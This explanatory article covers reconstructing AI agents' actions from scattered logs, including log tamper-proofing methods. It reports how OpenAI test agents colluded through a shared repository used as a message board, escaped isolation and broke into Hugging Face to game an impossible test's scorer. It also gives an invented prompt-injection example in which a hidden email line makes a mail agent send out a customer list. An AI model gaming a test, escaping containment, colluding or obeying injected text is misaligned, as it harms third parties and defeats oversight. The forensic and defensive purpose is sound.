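# Reconstructing what an AI system did from incomplete, distributed logs

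## What does reconstructing an AI system's actions involve?

Reconstructing an AI system's actions means using the records that computers kept while it ran to work out, after something has gone wrong, what the system did, in what order, and who instigated it. It is a branch of digital forensics, the examination of computer records as evidence. It mostly concerns AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. An agent can work for hours on machines that belong to several companies, and many copies of it can run at once. Each company keeps records of its own machines and usually cannot see anyone else's. Some of those records have gaps, and a few are false.

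### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of its production systems, the machines that serve real users. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws, using ExploitGym, a set of tasks designed for such tests. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and the other was a research model it did not intend to release. Each running copy of an agent, or instance, had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep the instances isolated from one another and from the open internet.

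That separation failed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident on OpenAI's premises for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of instances. Roughly 1,200 of them found one another through a shared package repository (a server from which programs download software components) and used it as a message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these instances later took part in the attack. Many had an impossible task, because the flaw they had to exploit was not exploitable, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score.

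OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives the order of events. Instances reached the public internet on 8 July. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face users' login credentials, which were already exposed online, and posted them to the message board. On 11 July an instance first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and in under 13 hours the instances had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of machines that a company manages as one). By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories.

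The two companies then spent several days investigating the same event without knowing it:

- On 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events and had concluded that an autonomous agent system was behind them, but it did not know which model. It had already reported the matter to law enforcement.
- On 17 July OpenAI, which was a Hugging Face customer, got in touch to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.
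- On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research infrastructure. This activity had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, and at that point OpenAI had no reason to link the two.
- On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also come across the same outside account, and the network name of OpenAI's package repository.
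- On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, five days after a disclosure in which, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out, the victim could not name the attacker.

OpenAI had some of the evidence well before the attack, but the people responsible for incident response did not yet understand its significance. According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to instances that were using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided that the test could continue. OpenAI now accepts that early signals of this kind could have led to a faster response.

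### Why no single log was enough

A log is a list of entries, called records, that a program writes as it runs. In the July incident, the important records were in four places.

OpenAI had the transcripts, which store the sequence of each instance's inputs, reasoning, actions and results. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 of them. Transcripts are the only records that include the model's reasoning, but when an instance sends a command to a remote server, the reply is the only information its transcript contains about that server.

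The message board was in the package repository, which ran on OpenAI's infrastructure. The instances wrote the messages, so the board's contents are closer to intercepted correspondence than to a company's log. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of the messages and warn that these may contain small errors. Published accounts differ on what happened to an earlier board. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, draws on a conference talk by OpenAI and lists deleting the board's messages among the company's steps after an outage on 4 July. According to OpenAI's written report, the company took the repository offline and preserved its storage. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI kept a copy before deleting the messages, but an investigator would need to know whether it did.

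Hugging Face had server logs from the machines that process datasets and from the interface that outside programs use to query the site. These logs recorded what reached its systems and what those systems did in response.

A customer of Modal, a cloud computing provider, involuntarily held the fourth set, because the instances had taken over its sandbox (a closed environment for running code) and used it as a staging post. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox. Its best account of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), is a technical timeline published on 27 July and based largely on those logs. According to the timeline's summary, which the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, it covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters of related activity,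 from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July UTC, and Hugging Face matched these actions against its own platform logs.

An investigator's conclusions depend on which of these records are available. Hugging Face, which had the commands but no transcripts, wrote of "the agent" in the singular and believed it was trying to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the reasoning, counted about 700 participants and concluded that the main motive was to learn how the scorer, the program that marks the test, worked. Many of the instances were already confident that their task had no solution, which makes the second explanation more plausible. Server logs alone probably could not have settled the question, since an agent looking for answers would open many of the same files as one looking for the marking scheme.

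More records turned up in places nobody had planned for. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes 544 objects that a threat-monitoring service catalogued in two public repositories where the agents had stored working material; the service retrieved 510 of them. The objects span eight hours and 36 minutes, or 8%, of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, includes over 80,000 pieces of attack code that a group of outside researchers rebuilt from public shortened links. Hugging Face replied that it already knew of the code from other copies, but it had not known of this list of links, which had been open to anyone for more than two months. These totals can't be added together because actions, messages and pieces of code are different units, and the same event can appear in all three counts.

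Outsiders are worst off when the only copy they can reach is on a public site. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes a different group of agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's and left about 18,000 posts on public wikis. The people who found the posts could read them but not the agents' reasoning, which stayed inside OpenAI. Two of the wikis kept old versions of a page only for edits above a certain length (64 characters on one, 100 on the other), and a few deleted pages are permanently lost.

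### How an agent's action becomes a record

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message by itself. To make an agent, the operator (the person or organisation that runs it) connects the model to software that can. The software gives the model an instruction and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. The model replies with a request, in a fixed format, to use one of these tools, for example to open a named file. The software opens the file and adds its contents to the text so far. The model then receives this longer text and produces its next request. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit on time or cost.

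A tool call is one request together with its result. The context window is the text available to the model at a given turn. Its size is limited, so on a long job the software may drop older text or replace it with a summary. The stored transcript can therefore contain text that was no longer in the context window when the model acted.

The model never accesses the file directly, so a single action can leave two records. The software around the model writes one in the transcript, and the machine that delivered the file writes the other in its log. Because the records come from different sources, and often have different owners, an investigator can check one against the other.

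A log belongs to one machine or service and mixes together everything that happened there; a web server's log, for example, contains every visitor's requests. A trace is the set of records, from one or more machines, that belong to one course of action. The investigator usually has to assemble the trace by picking out the right entries from whatever logs were kept and joining them up.

In an invented example, a wholesaler runs an agent that answers its mail. The wholesaler rents the model from a developer, the company that trains and serves it, and buys its mailbox from a second company and its file storage from a third. One morning a clerk starts the agent under her own login.

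| Step | What happens | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clerk tells the agent to answer the morning's mail from suppliers | Wholesaler, developer |
| 2 | The agent opens an email with a request for the price list; a line in white type adds a request for the customer list | Mail company, wholesaler, developer |
| 3 | The model produces a request to open the customer list | Wholesaler, developer |
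| 4 | The storage company's server delivers the file | Storage company, wholesaler, developer |
| 5 | The agent sends the file to the address in the email | Mail company, wholesaler, developer |
| 6 | Someone at that address downloads the file and passes it on | The recipient's mail company |

The wholesaler has its transcript, and the developer has the text that passed through its model, if it keeps that text. The full trace is spread over five organisations, one of which has no business relationship with the wholesaler.

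### Four separate questions

An investigator who collects these records has to ask whether each one is authentic, in what order events happened, what is missing, and who or what was responsible. The same log can be good evidence for one of these questions and poor evidence for another.

Authenticity covers integrity, meaning that nobody has changed a record since a program wrote it, and source fidelity, meaning that the record was true when the program wrote it. Suppose the wholesaler's software stores each transcript entry with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data that changes if the data change. The investigator recomputes the hashes and they all match, so the transcript has integrity. But the transcript's entry for step 4 records the agent opening the price list, while the storage company's log records the same request fetching the customer list. A faulty or hostile program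 on the wholesaler's machine had reported the wrong file name, and the software stored and hashed that name. The hash can't reveal the error because the entry was already false when the software computed the hash. In practice, about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some tool calls in which the recorded command was not the command that ran.

Now suppose that both logs are authentic and accurate about the file, but the mail company's log shows the customer list leaving at 09:02 and the storage company's log shows the agent fetching it at 09:04. The agent cannot have attached a file it did not have, so either one of the clocks is wrong or the agent had an earlier copy. The investigator cannot determine which by sorting the entries by time. The order matters for blame because, if the agent fetched the customer list before it opened the email, the hidden line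 cannot have been the reason.

Completeness is the share of relevant events that the available records capture. The wholesaler's transcript covers five of the six steps, and the mail company's log covers two. We know these fractions only because the example was invented with six steps. In a real case, the investigator can count the events recovered but doesn't know how many occurred. Hugging Face's figure of 17,600 counts the actions it recovered, and that number alone doesn't show whether they were nearly all of the actions or half. The gap at step 6 is hard to detect because a transcript with every entry intact contains no sign that the file travelled any further.

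Attribution links an action to the instance, model, account, instruction or person behind it. The storage company's log entry for step 4 carries the clerk's account name because the agent was using her login. The entry is unaltered and gives the correct time and file, but a manager who had only that log would conclude that the clerk had opened the customer list. With the transcript, the manager would see that an agent did it. The action could also be attributed to the hidden line in the email, which is a prompt injection (an instruction placed in material that an agent reads, which the agent then follows). Other candidates are whoever wrote the email and the wholesaler, which gave a mail-answering agent access to its customer list.

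Hugging Face had a similar difficulty on 16 July. It had a long and detailed record of the attacker's actions, but the two possible sources it suggested were both wrong: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. Credentials, a network name and an outside account that appeared in both companies' investigations linked the attack to OpenAI, but didn't identify the model. OpenAI then reviewed its own instances' activity and attributed most of the intrusion to the research model and a smaller number of actions, including running code on one Hugging Face worker, to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

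## What records does an AI agent leave, and who holds them?

OpenAI could attribute the July intrusion to particular models because it had run the agents itself and had their transcripts. Most investigators will have less, perhaps a computer on which somebody ran an agent and a few weeks to ask the model's developer for its copy of the data. How much they can reconstruct depends on what records the agent's software writes to disk, how soon it deletes those records, and which other companies received some of them.

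*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes the records left by OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Gruber and Hilgert believe theirs is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. OpenClaw can send email, control a web browser, edit files and run commands, and it can start scheduled jobs with nobody present. The person who installs it is normally both its user and its operator. OpenClaw runs on that person's computer, but the model usually runs on a developer's servers.

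### How the OpenClaw study worked

Gruber and Hilgert first read OpenClaw's source code to find out where the program stores its data. Then, on a virtual machine (a simulated computer whose entire disk can be copied at any moment), they installed the program, set it up and gave it various tasks as a series of controlled actions. After each action, they copied the disk and compared the copy with the previous one. Their software listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, contents or timestamps, and they filtered out changes unrelated to the action. Finally, they opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed.

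The method works because the researchers already knew what had happened. Once they had established which file an action changes, an investigator could look for that file on a machine with an unknown history. Their catalogue covers only one version of OpenClaw on Debian Linux, and it leaves out the computer's working memory and network traffic. They did not test how well the records survive over months of use. OpenClaw's code also changed quickly during the study, so later versions may store some things elsewhere.

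### What OpenClaw keeps

Almost everything specific to OpenClaw is in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The most valuable files are the transcripts, one for each session, which is OpenClaw's term for a long-running conversation. When the model requests a tool, the transcript stores the tool's name, the details of the request and an identifier for that call. The result has the same identifier, so an investigator can match each request to its result even when other entries lie between them. The result also includes the output, the time and a marker for errors. For a command, it may also include how long the command ran and its exit code, a number that indicates success or failure.

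Gruber and Hilgert sort the records into five groups, which they call planes:

- Reasoning covers how the model reached its decisions. The transcript contains whatever reasoning text the developer returned, and it notes any switch to another model during the session.
- Configuration covers what the agent was and what it could do. A settings file lists the model, the messaging channels and the permissions, while separate text files describe the agent's persona and limits. OpenClaw also keeps dated backups of the settings, from which an investigator can estimate which ones applied on a given day.
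- Knowledge covers the information the agent had accumulated. OpenClaw stores daily notes, a longer-term memory file and a profile of the user, with details such as their time zone and current projects.
- Communication covers who exchanged messages with the agent. The transcript has the user's messages and their times. Messages from Telegram can also include the sender's display name, username and account number.
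- Actions covers what the agent did. The main sources are the tool calls and their results, but OpenClaw also keeps a separate history of scheduled jobs, which helps to identify activity that no user message had prompted.

The five planes are best used as a checklist of questions, because one transcript can supply evidence for all of them. Gruber and Hilgert derived the planes from OpenClaw and tested them only against the published findings of two other studies. All the records in those studies fitted the planes, but examiners of a different kind of agent may need to add more.

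The checklist is useful because records can be in unexpected places. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the model sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file of periodic tasks, so an investigator who checked only the scheduled jobs could miss the reminder.

A transcript can also contain more than the user saw. With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the final answer to the messaging app and leaves out the reasoning and the details of the tool calls. With others, it does not enforce this filter. If a dispute is about whether the user knew that the agent was sending files to a stranger, a transcript that includes the tool call does not prove that the user saw it.

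### What OpenClaw deletes or never stores

OpenClaw also records its activity in runtime logs, which are daily files of technical events stored outside the main folder. Tool calls have the same identifiers in the logs and the transcript, so an investigator can compare the two. A tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone tampered with the transcript. The logs can also list the tools available to the model during a run, which the other files may not preserve.

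OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old when its logging component starts or when someone changes the logging settings. An investigator who restarts it to see how it behaves could therefore destroy evidence, so it is safer to copy the disk first.

A more serious gap is that OpenClaw does not store the text it puts in the model's context window. It assembles this text from the conversation, the configuration, the memory files and other material, then sends it to the model. It sometimes keeps a list of the files it inserted and how many characters each contributed, but this list may describe only the latest exchange.

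Suppose an agent deletes a folder of photographs on Tuesday after OpenClaw inserts its long-term memory file into the context window. The file contains an old note that the folder holds only duplicates. On Wednesday the user corrects the note in a text editor. An investigator who looks on Friday finds the deletion in the transcript but only the corrected note in the memory file. The investigator could recover the old wording if the agent had written the note, because the transcript would include the tool call that wrote it. If the user had written it, the transcript might contain neither the note nor the correction, and the agent would appear to have deleted the photographs for no reason.

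The daily notes are less vulnerable, because OpenClaw only adds to them. The long-term memory and the user profile can change at any time, so the version on disk may not be the one the model received. If OpenClaw has replaced earlier conversation in the context window with a summary, the transcript at least marks where this happened.

OpenClaw also keeps short-lived records of subagents, the further instances an agent starts to handle part of a job. Each entry in its subagent register lists the task and the start and end times. Depending on the settings, OpenClaw removes the entry as soon as the subagent finishes or after a deadline, by default 60 minutes after the entry was created. The subagent's transcript often stays on disk, and an investigator can link it to the main agent through a session identifier. Without that link, the investigator could easily mistake the main agent's opening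 instructions for a person's, because they are labelled "user".

Deleted OpenClaw conversations are easy to recover. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index but leaves the transcript in the same folder, adding the word "deleted" and a timestamp to its name. An investigator who relied on the index would miss the conversation, but could find it and see when the user deleted it by listing the folder's contents.

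### Why reasoning is only partial evidence

Many current models produce reasoning before they answer or request a tool. This reasoning appears to be the best evidence of why an agent acted, and traditional software leaves nothing comparable. The model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer decides how much of the reasoning the operator receives. Some developers provide the full text. The developers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini instead return a summary and an encrypted token, unreadable to the operator, that represents the model's internal reasoning.

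OpenClaw stores whatever it receives. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in their example configuration, comprehensive and informative. They also warn that an investigator with only the operator's files sees only the reasoning that the developer chose to release, and nobody has yet shown how to recover the rest from the encrypted tokens. Wijk and colleagues avoided this problem in July because they worked on OpenAI's premises. An ordinary customer using the same model would probably have had summaries at most.

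A full record of the model's reasoning would not settle every question either. Gruber and Hilgert cite tests, some of them by developers, in which models often did not mention the cues that had influenced their answers. If the wholesaler's agent opened the customer list and the hidden line in the email appears in its reasoning, that is good evidence that the line played a part. If the only reason recorded is that a supplier needed the list, the investigator can't rule out the hidden line as the cause. The tool call and the storage company's log are better evidence of whether the agent opened the file than any explanation the model gave.

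### What researchers recovered from other systems

OpenClaw keeps richer records than AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building teams of agents that exchange messages. For *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen*, Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2024) ran three small jobs on a Windows virtual machine. The agents had to write a program that counts prime numbers, draft a marketing email for car insurance, and give an example of code that might crash a program. In each job, one agent stood in for the human user and another did the work. The researchers recorded the network traffic, stopped the program after three messages, and immediately saved copies of the disk and working memory.

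The disk showed when someone had installed AutoGen and contained the script with the user's first instruction. The network traffic showed connections to OpenAI's servers, but the content was encrypted and the researchers did not try to decrypt it. Only the working memory contained parts of the model's answers, and its contents varied from job to job. A real investigation would probably recover less, because computers constantly reuse memory and investigators rarely arrive within seconds.

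AutoGen's developers had deprecated its logging function (marked it as no longer recommended) by the version that Walker and colleagues tested. Partly for that reason, the researchers could not reliably tell whether a person or an agent had written a given prompt. Gruber and Hilgert add that Walker and colleagues did not include reasoning or structured tool records among their search categories. The study is therefore stronger evidence of how little AutoGen stored by default than of what a broader search might have found.

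The ChatGPT mobile app stores plenty of conversation data but almost no evidence of actions. Gruber and Hilgert list what Dragonas, Lambrinoudakis and Nakoutis recovered when they examined the app in 2024: chat messages, voice recordings, uploaded images and files, the user's custom instructions, and account and device identifiers. The app also stored the model version, but no reasoning. It had no scheduled jobs or local tool calls to record, because it was a chat program and did not act on the phone as an agent would.

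The copy on a phone can also disappear quickly. In an early iPhone test, Dakota State University (2023) found a saved ChatGPT conversation but no sign of one that the examiner had deleted. After the examiner removed the app, the only remaining trace was the app's name in a system database. Later versions of the app may behave differently.

Some people also run the model on their own computer. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examines three popular programs for doing this (Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp) on Windows and Linux, and documents prompt histories, configuration files and copies of the models. These files can matter more than their equivalents in OpenClaw, because the developer of a model running offline has no second copy of the conversation.

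Operators can make up for some of these gaps by recording each call to the model. *Towards Large Language Model (LLM) Forensics Using LLM-based Invocation Log Analysis* (Chernyshev, Baig and Doss, 2024) calls this invocation logging and tests it on a web application built on GPT-3.5. In the test, as described in the survey *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), a user typed a question in ordinary language, the model turned it into a database command, and the application ran the command. The researchers wrote malicious prompts intended to delete tables or get around access restrictions. For each call, the application logged the time, a unique request number, the prompt and the model's output.

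They asked 13 models to identify the attacks in these logs. According to their abstract, some models showed potential for the task, and the results depended on the settings and on how much of the log a model could read at once.

A log of this kind is easy to keep and would have recorded the prompts and answers, which Walker and colleagues could not determine. But the fields the survey lists cover only the exchange with the model. If the output is a command to delete a table, an investigator still needs the database's log to find out whether the database carried it out.

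### How long developers keep their copies

An operator that has lost its own records can ask the model's developer for its logs, but only for a limited time. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or to protect its services or other people from harm.

OpenAI separately stores data that particular features need. Its Responses feature, which returns the model's output to an operator's software, saves data for 30 days by default. Conversations and Agents keep their data until the customer deletes it. An agent can also run code in a container, a temporary computing environment that OpenAI hosts. OpenAI deletes the files in a container when the container expires, so the record of a command can outlast the files that the command created.

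Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes a similar default for API customers. The company deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, unless it needs to keep them longer to comply with the law or enforce its usage policy. Separate agreements and features that let customers control storage can also change the period.

Some incidents take longer than these periods to come to light. If the wholesaler discovered after six weeks that its customer list had leaked, the developer's default logs would normally be gone. The wholesaler would have to rely on its own transcript and whatever the mail and storage companies had kept. If an ordinary API customer had run the July agents, the default logs would also have expired before outside researchers published their list of links to the attack code.

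Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer does not keep the content of their requests. This protects confidential material, but it also removes a copy that an investigator could have compared with the operator's. OpenAI's Agents and Conversations features can still store data when zero data retention is on, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes code execution from zero data retention.

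Both companies have also reserved the right to keep more data from their most capable models or from particular customers. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for a given customer and model, after written notice, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and review content that its automated checks flag as a possible violation. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced a policy for its Mythos-class models and future models that it designates as similarly capable. The policy changes retention only for organisations with zero-retention workspaces. Anthropic says consumer plans are unaffected because it already retains their inputs and outputs, which implies that it now retains these organisations' data too.

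For consumers, the time limit for recovering a conversation usually starts when they delete it. OpenAI removes deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same limit for deleted Claude chats, which disappear from the user's own history immediately. Either company may remove the data sooner, so an investigator who finds no chats on a phone should contact the developer right away. Businesses that use ChatGPT can prepare by exporting conversation logs through OpenAI's compliance service, since OpenAI keeps data internally for no more than 30 days after a deletion request made through that service.

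These retention periods don't apply to the other companies an agent contacts. According to OpenAI's documentation, data sent to an outside tool falls under that provider's retention policy. A victim's logs likewise depend on the victim's settings, and the operator may not know the victim exists until it complains.

### Records, holders and limits

The retention periods below are defaults for the products discussed above. An operator's settings, a legal hold (an order or duty to preserve evidence) or a special agreement can change them.

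| Record | Holder | Typical retention | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcript | Operator, often on its own device | In OpenClaw, the file stays on disk even after the user deletes the session | The full context window; reasoning that the developer withheld; later effects on other machines |
| Runtime log | Operator's device | About 24 hours in OpenClaw, with deletion at the next start or change of logging settings | Events from earlier days; the reasons for an action |
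| Configuration and memory files | Operator's device | Current version, plus backups of OpenClaw's settings | Which version of a memory file the model received |
| Register of subagents | Operator's device | Removed on completion or after about 60 minutes in OpenClaw | The subagent's individual tool calls |
| Chat history in a phone app | User's device | Until the user deletes the chat or the app, in the 2023 iPhone test | The model's reasoning |
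| Working memory and network traffic | Operator's device | Memory lasts until the computer reuses it; traffic survives only if someone captured it | A complete conversation; the content of encrypted traffic |
| API inputs and outputs | Developer; also the operator if it logs each call | Up to 30 days by default at OpenAI and Anthropic; as long as the operator chooses for its own log | Whether another system carried out the model's request |
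| Stored conversations and agents | Developer | Until the customer deletes them, for OpenAI's Conversations and Agents features | Changes on outside systems that no tool result returned |
| Files in a hosted container | Developer | Until the container expires or the customer deletes it, at OpenAI | Anything that happened outside the container |
| Server log of a tool or service | Tool provider | Set by the provider | The instruction or reasoning behind the request |
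| Server log of an affected system | Affected third party | Set by that party | Which instance or model was responsible, unless an identifier links it to the operator's records |

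## How can a log be shown to be authentic?

Investigators must check that a record is unchanged and that it was accurate when written. Hashes, signatures and careful handling can show that it is unchanged. To check that it was accurate, they usually need another record of the same event, preferably from a machine that the agent did not control.

### Copying evidence and handing it over

The wholesaler's transcript might pass from the wholesaler's computer to an outside investigator, and then to the storage company's lawyers. Anyone who holds it could change it, by accident or on purpose. The usual guidance on preventing this is the international standard ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition and preservation of digital evidence* (2012). ISO confirmed it unchanged in 2018, according to ISO27001security, a website about this family of standards.

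In outline, the procedure has four steps:

1. Identify the evidence. The investigator searches for records that might matter and writes down where each one was.
2. Copy it. The standard distinguishes acquisition, which means copying a defined set of data, from collection, which means taking away the device itself. It makes sense to start with whatever will disappear soonest, such as working memory or a log that the software deletes after a day.
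3. Hash it. The investigator computes a hash of the original and a hash of the copy. If they match, the two are identical, and anyone who receives the copy later can repeat the check.
4. Document each transfer. The record names the person who handed the evidence over and the person who received it, with the date, the reason and how they stored it. An annex to the standard sets out the minimum documentation.

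The standard gives MD5 and SHA-1 as examples of hash functions. When it was published, researchers could already make two different files with the same MD5 hash, and they have since shown how to do this for SHA-1. This is a problem if the person who created a file is also a suspect, because they could have prepared an innocent version and a guilty version with the same hash in advance. SHA-256, a newer function, has no known weakness of this kind.

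The standard also requires the handling to be auditable, repeatable, reproducible and justifiable. The investigator must document every action, be able to get the same result with the same equipment and with different equipment, and be able to defend the choice of method. Police1, a news site for police officers, describes reproducibility more broadly, as another expert reaching the same conclusion. That goes beyond the standard, which covers the handling of evidence but not its analysis or its admissibility in court.

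Most of the equipment the standard lists is physical, such as hard drives, phones and cameras. An investigator can copy a hard drive personally, but often has to ask a company to export an agent's records. In July, Wijk and colleagues could not retrieve data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure, so they requested datasets, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

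A matching hash would have shown that Wijk and colleagues had the same files OpenAI sent, but not that OpenAI had sent everything relevant. OpenAI's copy of the message board's storage area contained about 20 million files and directories. Wijk and colleagues worked directly with the 1.2 million entries whose names began with the prefix the agents used for messages. They examined the rest with the help of an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they did not look like intentional communication.

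Custody also starts only when someone copies the log. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by its own account the agents had gained administrator permissions on the machines that ran it by 19 July. A hash computed on 20 July could reveal only changes made after it was computed. To cover the earlier period, the software has to protect the log while writing it.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the software computes a hash for each record and includes the previous record's hash in the calculation:

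`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)`

Here r_i is record number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain begins with a fixed value, h_0. The latest hash therefore depends on every record in the log and on their order.

The example below uses a toy hash function because SHA-256 is too complex to work out mentally. Each record is a two-digit number. The function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the record's number and keeps the last two digits. For the first record, the previous hash is set to 0. The five records come from the wholesaler's agent.

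| Record | Event | Record's number | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clerk gives the agent its instruction | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | The agent opens the supplier's email | 45 | 29 |
| 3 | The agent opens the customer list | 33 | 36 |
| 4 | The agent sends the file | 08 | 60 |
| 5 | The agent reports that it has finished | 71 | 91 |

For record 3, the calculation is 7 × 29 + 33 = 236, so the hash is 36.

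Suppose someone deletes record 3 to hide the fact that the agent opened the customer list. The investigator recalculates the chain, going from record 2 to record 4. This gives 7 × 29 + 8 = 211, so the hash should be 11, but the stored hash is 60. The mismatch shows that someone has tampered with the log at that point, but not what the missing record contained.

Deleting records 4 and 5 is harder to detect. The three remaining hashes, 12, 29 and 36, are all correct, so the log looks like the record of a shorter job in which the agent opened the customer list and then stopped. The investigator can detect the deletion only with information from outside the log. If the wholesaler had stored the latest hash (91) or the number of records (five) with someone else, that value would not match the shortened log.

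Lodging the latest hash gives better protection than lodging the number of records. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the log can also recalculate the hashes. A forger could remove record 3, change the hash of record 4 to 11 and that of record 5 to 48, and produce a log that passes every internal check. An invented record at the end would bring the total back to five. The lodged hash would still expose the forgery, because constructing a different log that ends in the same value is not feasible with a real hash function.

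A plain hash chain has no keys, so its security depends on someone keeping the latest hash where a forger can't change it. The alternative is to sign the hash. Only the holder of a private key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the private key is on the same machine as the log, an intruder who takes over that machine can sign a forged chain. Keeping the key on a separate machine is safer, provided that this machine will not sign two conflicting versions of the same log.

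### Merkle trees

To check a hash chain, an investigator needs all the records from a trusted starting point onwards. Checking a long log is therefore slow, and the records may reveal confidential information about people not involved in the incident.

A Merkle tree lets an investigator check that a record belongs to a log without having the rest of the log. The software hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, is left. To prove that record 3 belongs to a log of eight records, someone supplies the record and three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The investigator hashes record 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final value equals the root.

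The proof that a record belongs to a log grows by only one hash each time the log doubles in length. For a log of a million records (2^20 = 1,048,576), the proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

The storage company could therefore disclose the entry for the wholesaler's customer list without revealing any other customer's entries. If it had given the root to an outsider before the dispute began, it could also show that the entry already existed by then. A similar short proof shows that a newer version of the tree contains the older one unchanged, with new records added only at the end.

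A Merkle tree needs no secret key, but the investigator has to get its root from a trustworthy source. A company that supplies both the record and the root could have forged the record and built a new tree around it. A proof that one record is in the log also can't be used to detect events that the software never recorded.

### Forward-secure logs

A forward-secure log protects existing records even if an intruder takes over the machine that writes them and finds its current key. In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a well-known scheme of this kind.

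The machine starts with a secret key, K_1, and a trusted party keeps a copy elsewhere. For each record, the machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code, a value that only someone with that key can produce or check. It then hashes the key to make the next one, K_{i+1} = H(K_i), and erases the old key. Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who breaks in at record 4 and finds K_4 can calculate K_5 and all later keys, but not K_3.

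The intruder can forge record 4 and everything after it, but can't alter records 1 to 3 without making their codes invalid. The trusted party, who has K_1, can calculate all the keys and check every code.

An intruder can still delete record 2 and everything after it, but can't forge a continuation without K_2. An investigator will notice the missing records only if they have reason to expect the log to continue. One solution is for the software to write a closing record whenever it shuts down normally. If that record is missing, either the machine crashed or someone cut the log short.

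The scheme assumes that the machine erases its old keys, including any copies in backups. It also assumes that the holder of K_1, who can forge the entire log, is honest. If the operator holds K_1, a customer or regulator has no protection against a dishonest operator. Versions based on public-key signatures partly solve this problem by letting outsiders check the log without being able to forge it.

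### Outside witnesses

An outside witness, which could be a customer, a regulator or a commercial timestamping service, regularly receives the latest hash or root of a log and stores it with the time. The witness doesn't need to see the records. Websites' security certificates already rely on a similar system. Issuers enter certificates in public Merkle trees, and outsiders check that the trees' operators only add entries.

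An operator that sends witnesses a hash every hour can rewrite up to an hour of records before anyone has a hash to compare them with. A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and send the hashes of one to its customer and those of the other to a regulator. Each version would look consistent to the witness who had its hashes, so witnesses have to compare the hashes they receive. The method therefore relies on at least some witnesses being honest and in contact with one another, rather than on the operator keeping a key safe.

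### Why an unaltered log can still be false

All of these methods protect only a log's integrity. Even a perfect hash chain would not reveal that the file name in the wholesaler's transcript was wrong.

Showing that a log is authentic is difficult partly because a transcript contains statements from several sources. The request for a tool comes from the model, the result comes from another program, and the final message to the user is the model's own description of its work. The logging software may store all three exactly as it received them, even if the result is false or the final message describes an abandoned job as finished.

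A transcript with a false tool result can still be good evidence of the text the model received, and so of what it had reason to believe when it chose its next action, but it doesn't reliably show what the computer did. An investigator can check that by comparing the transcript with a record from another program, though agreement between the two is weak evidence if the agent could have changed both.

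### Where to record an agent's actions

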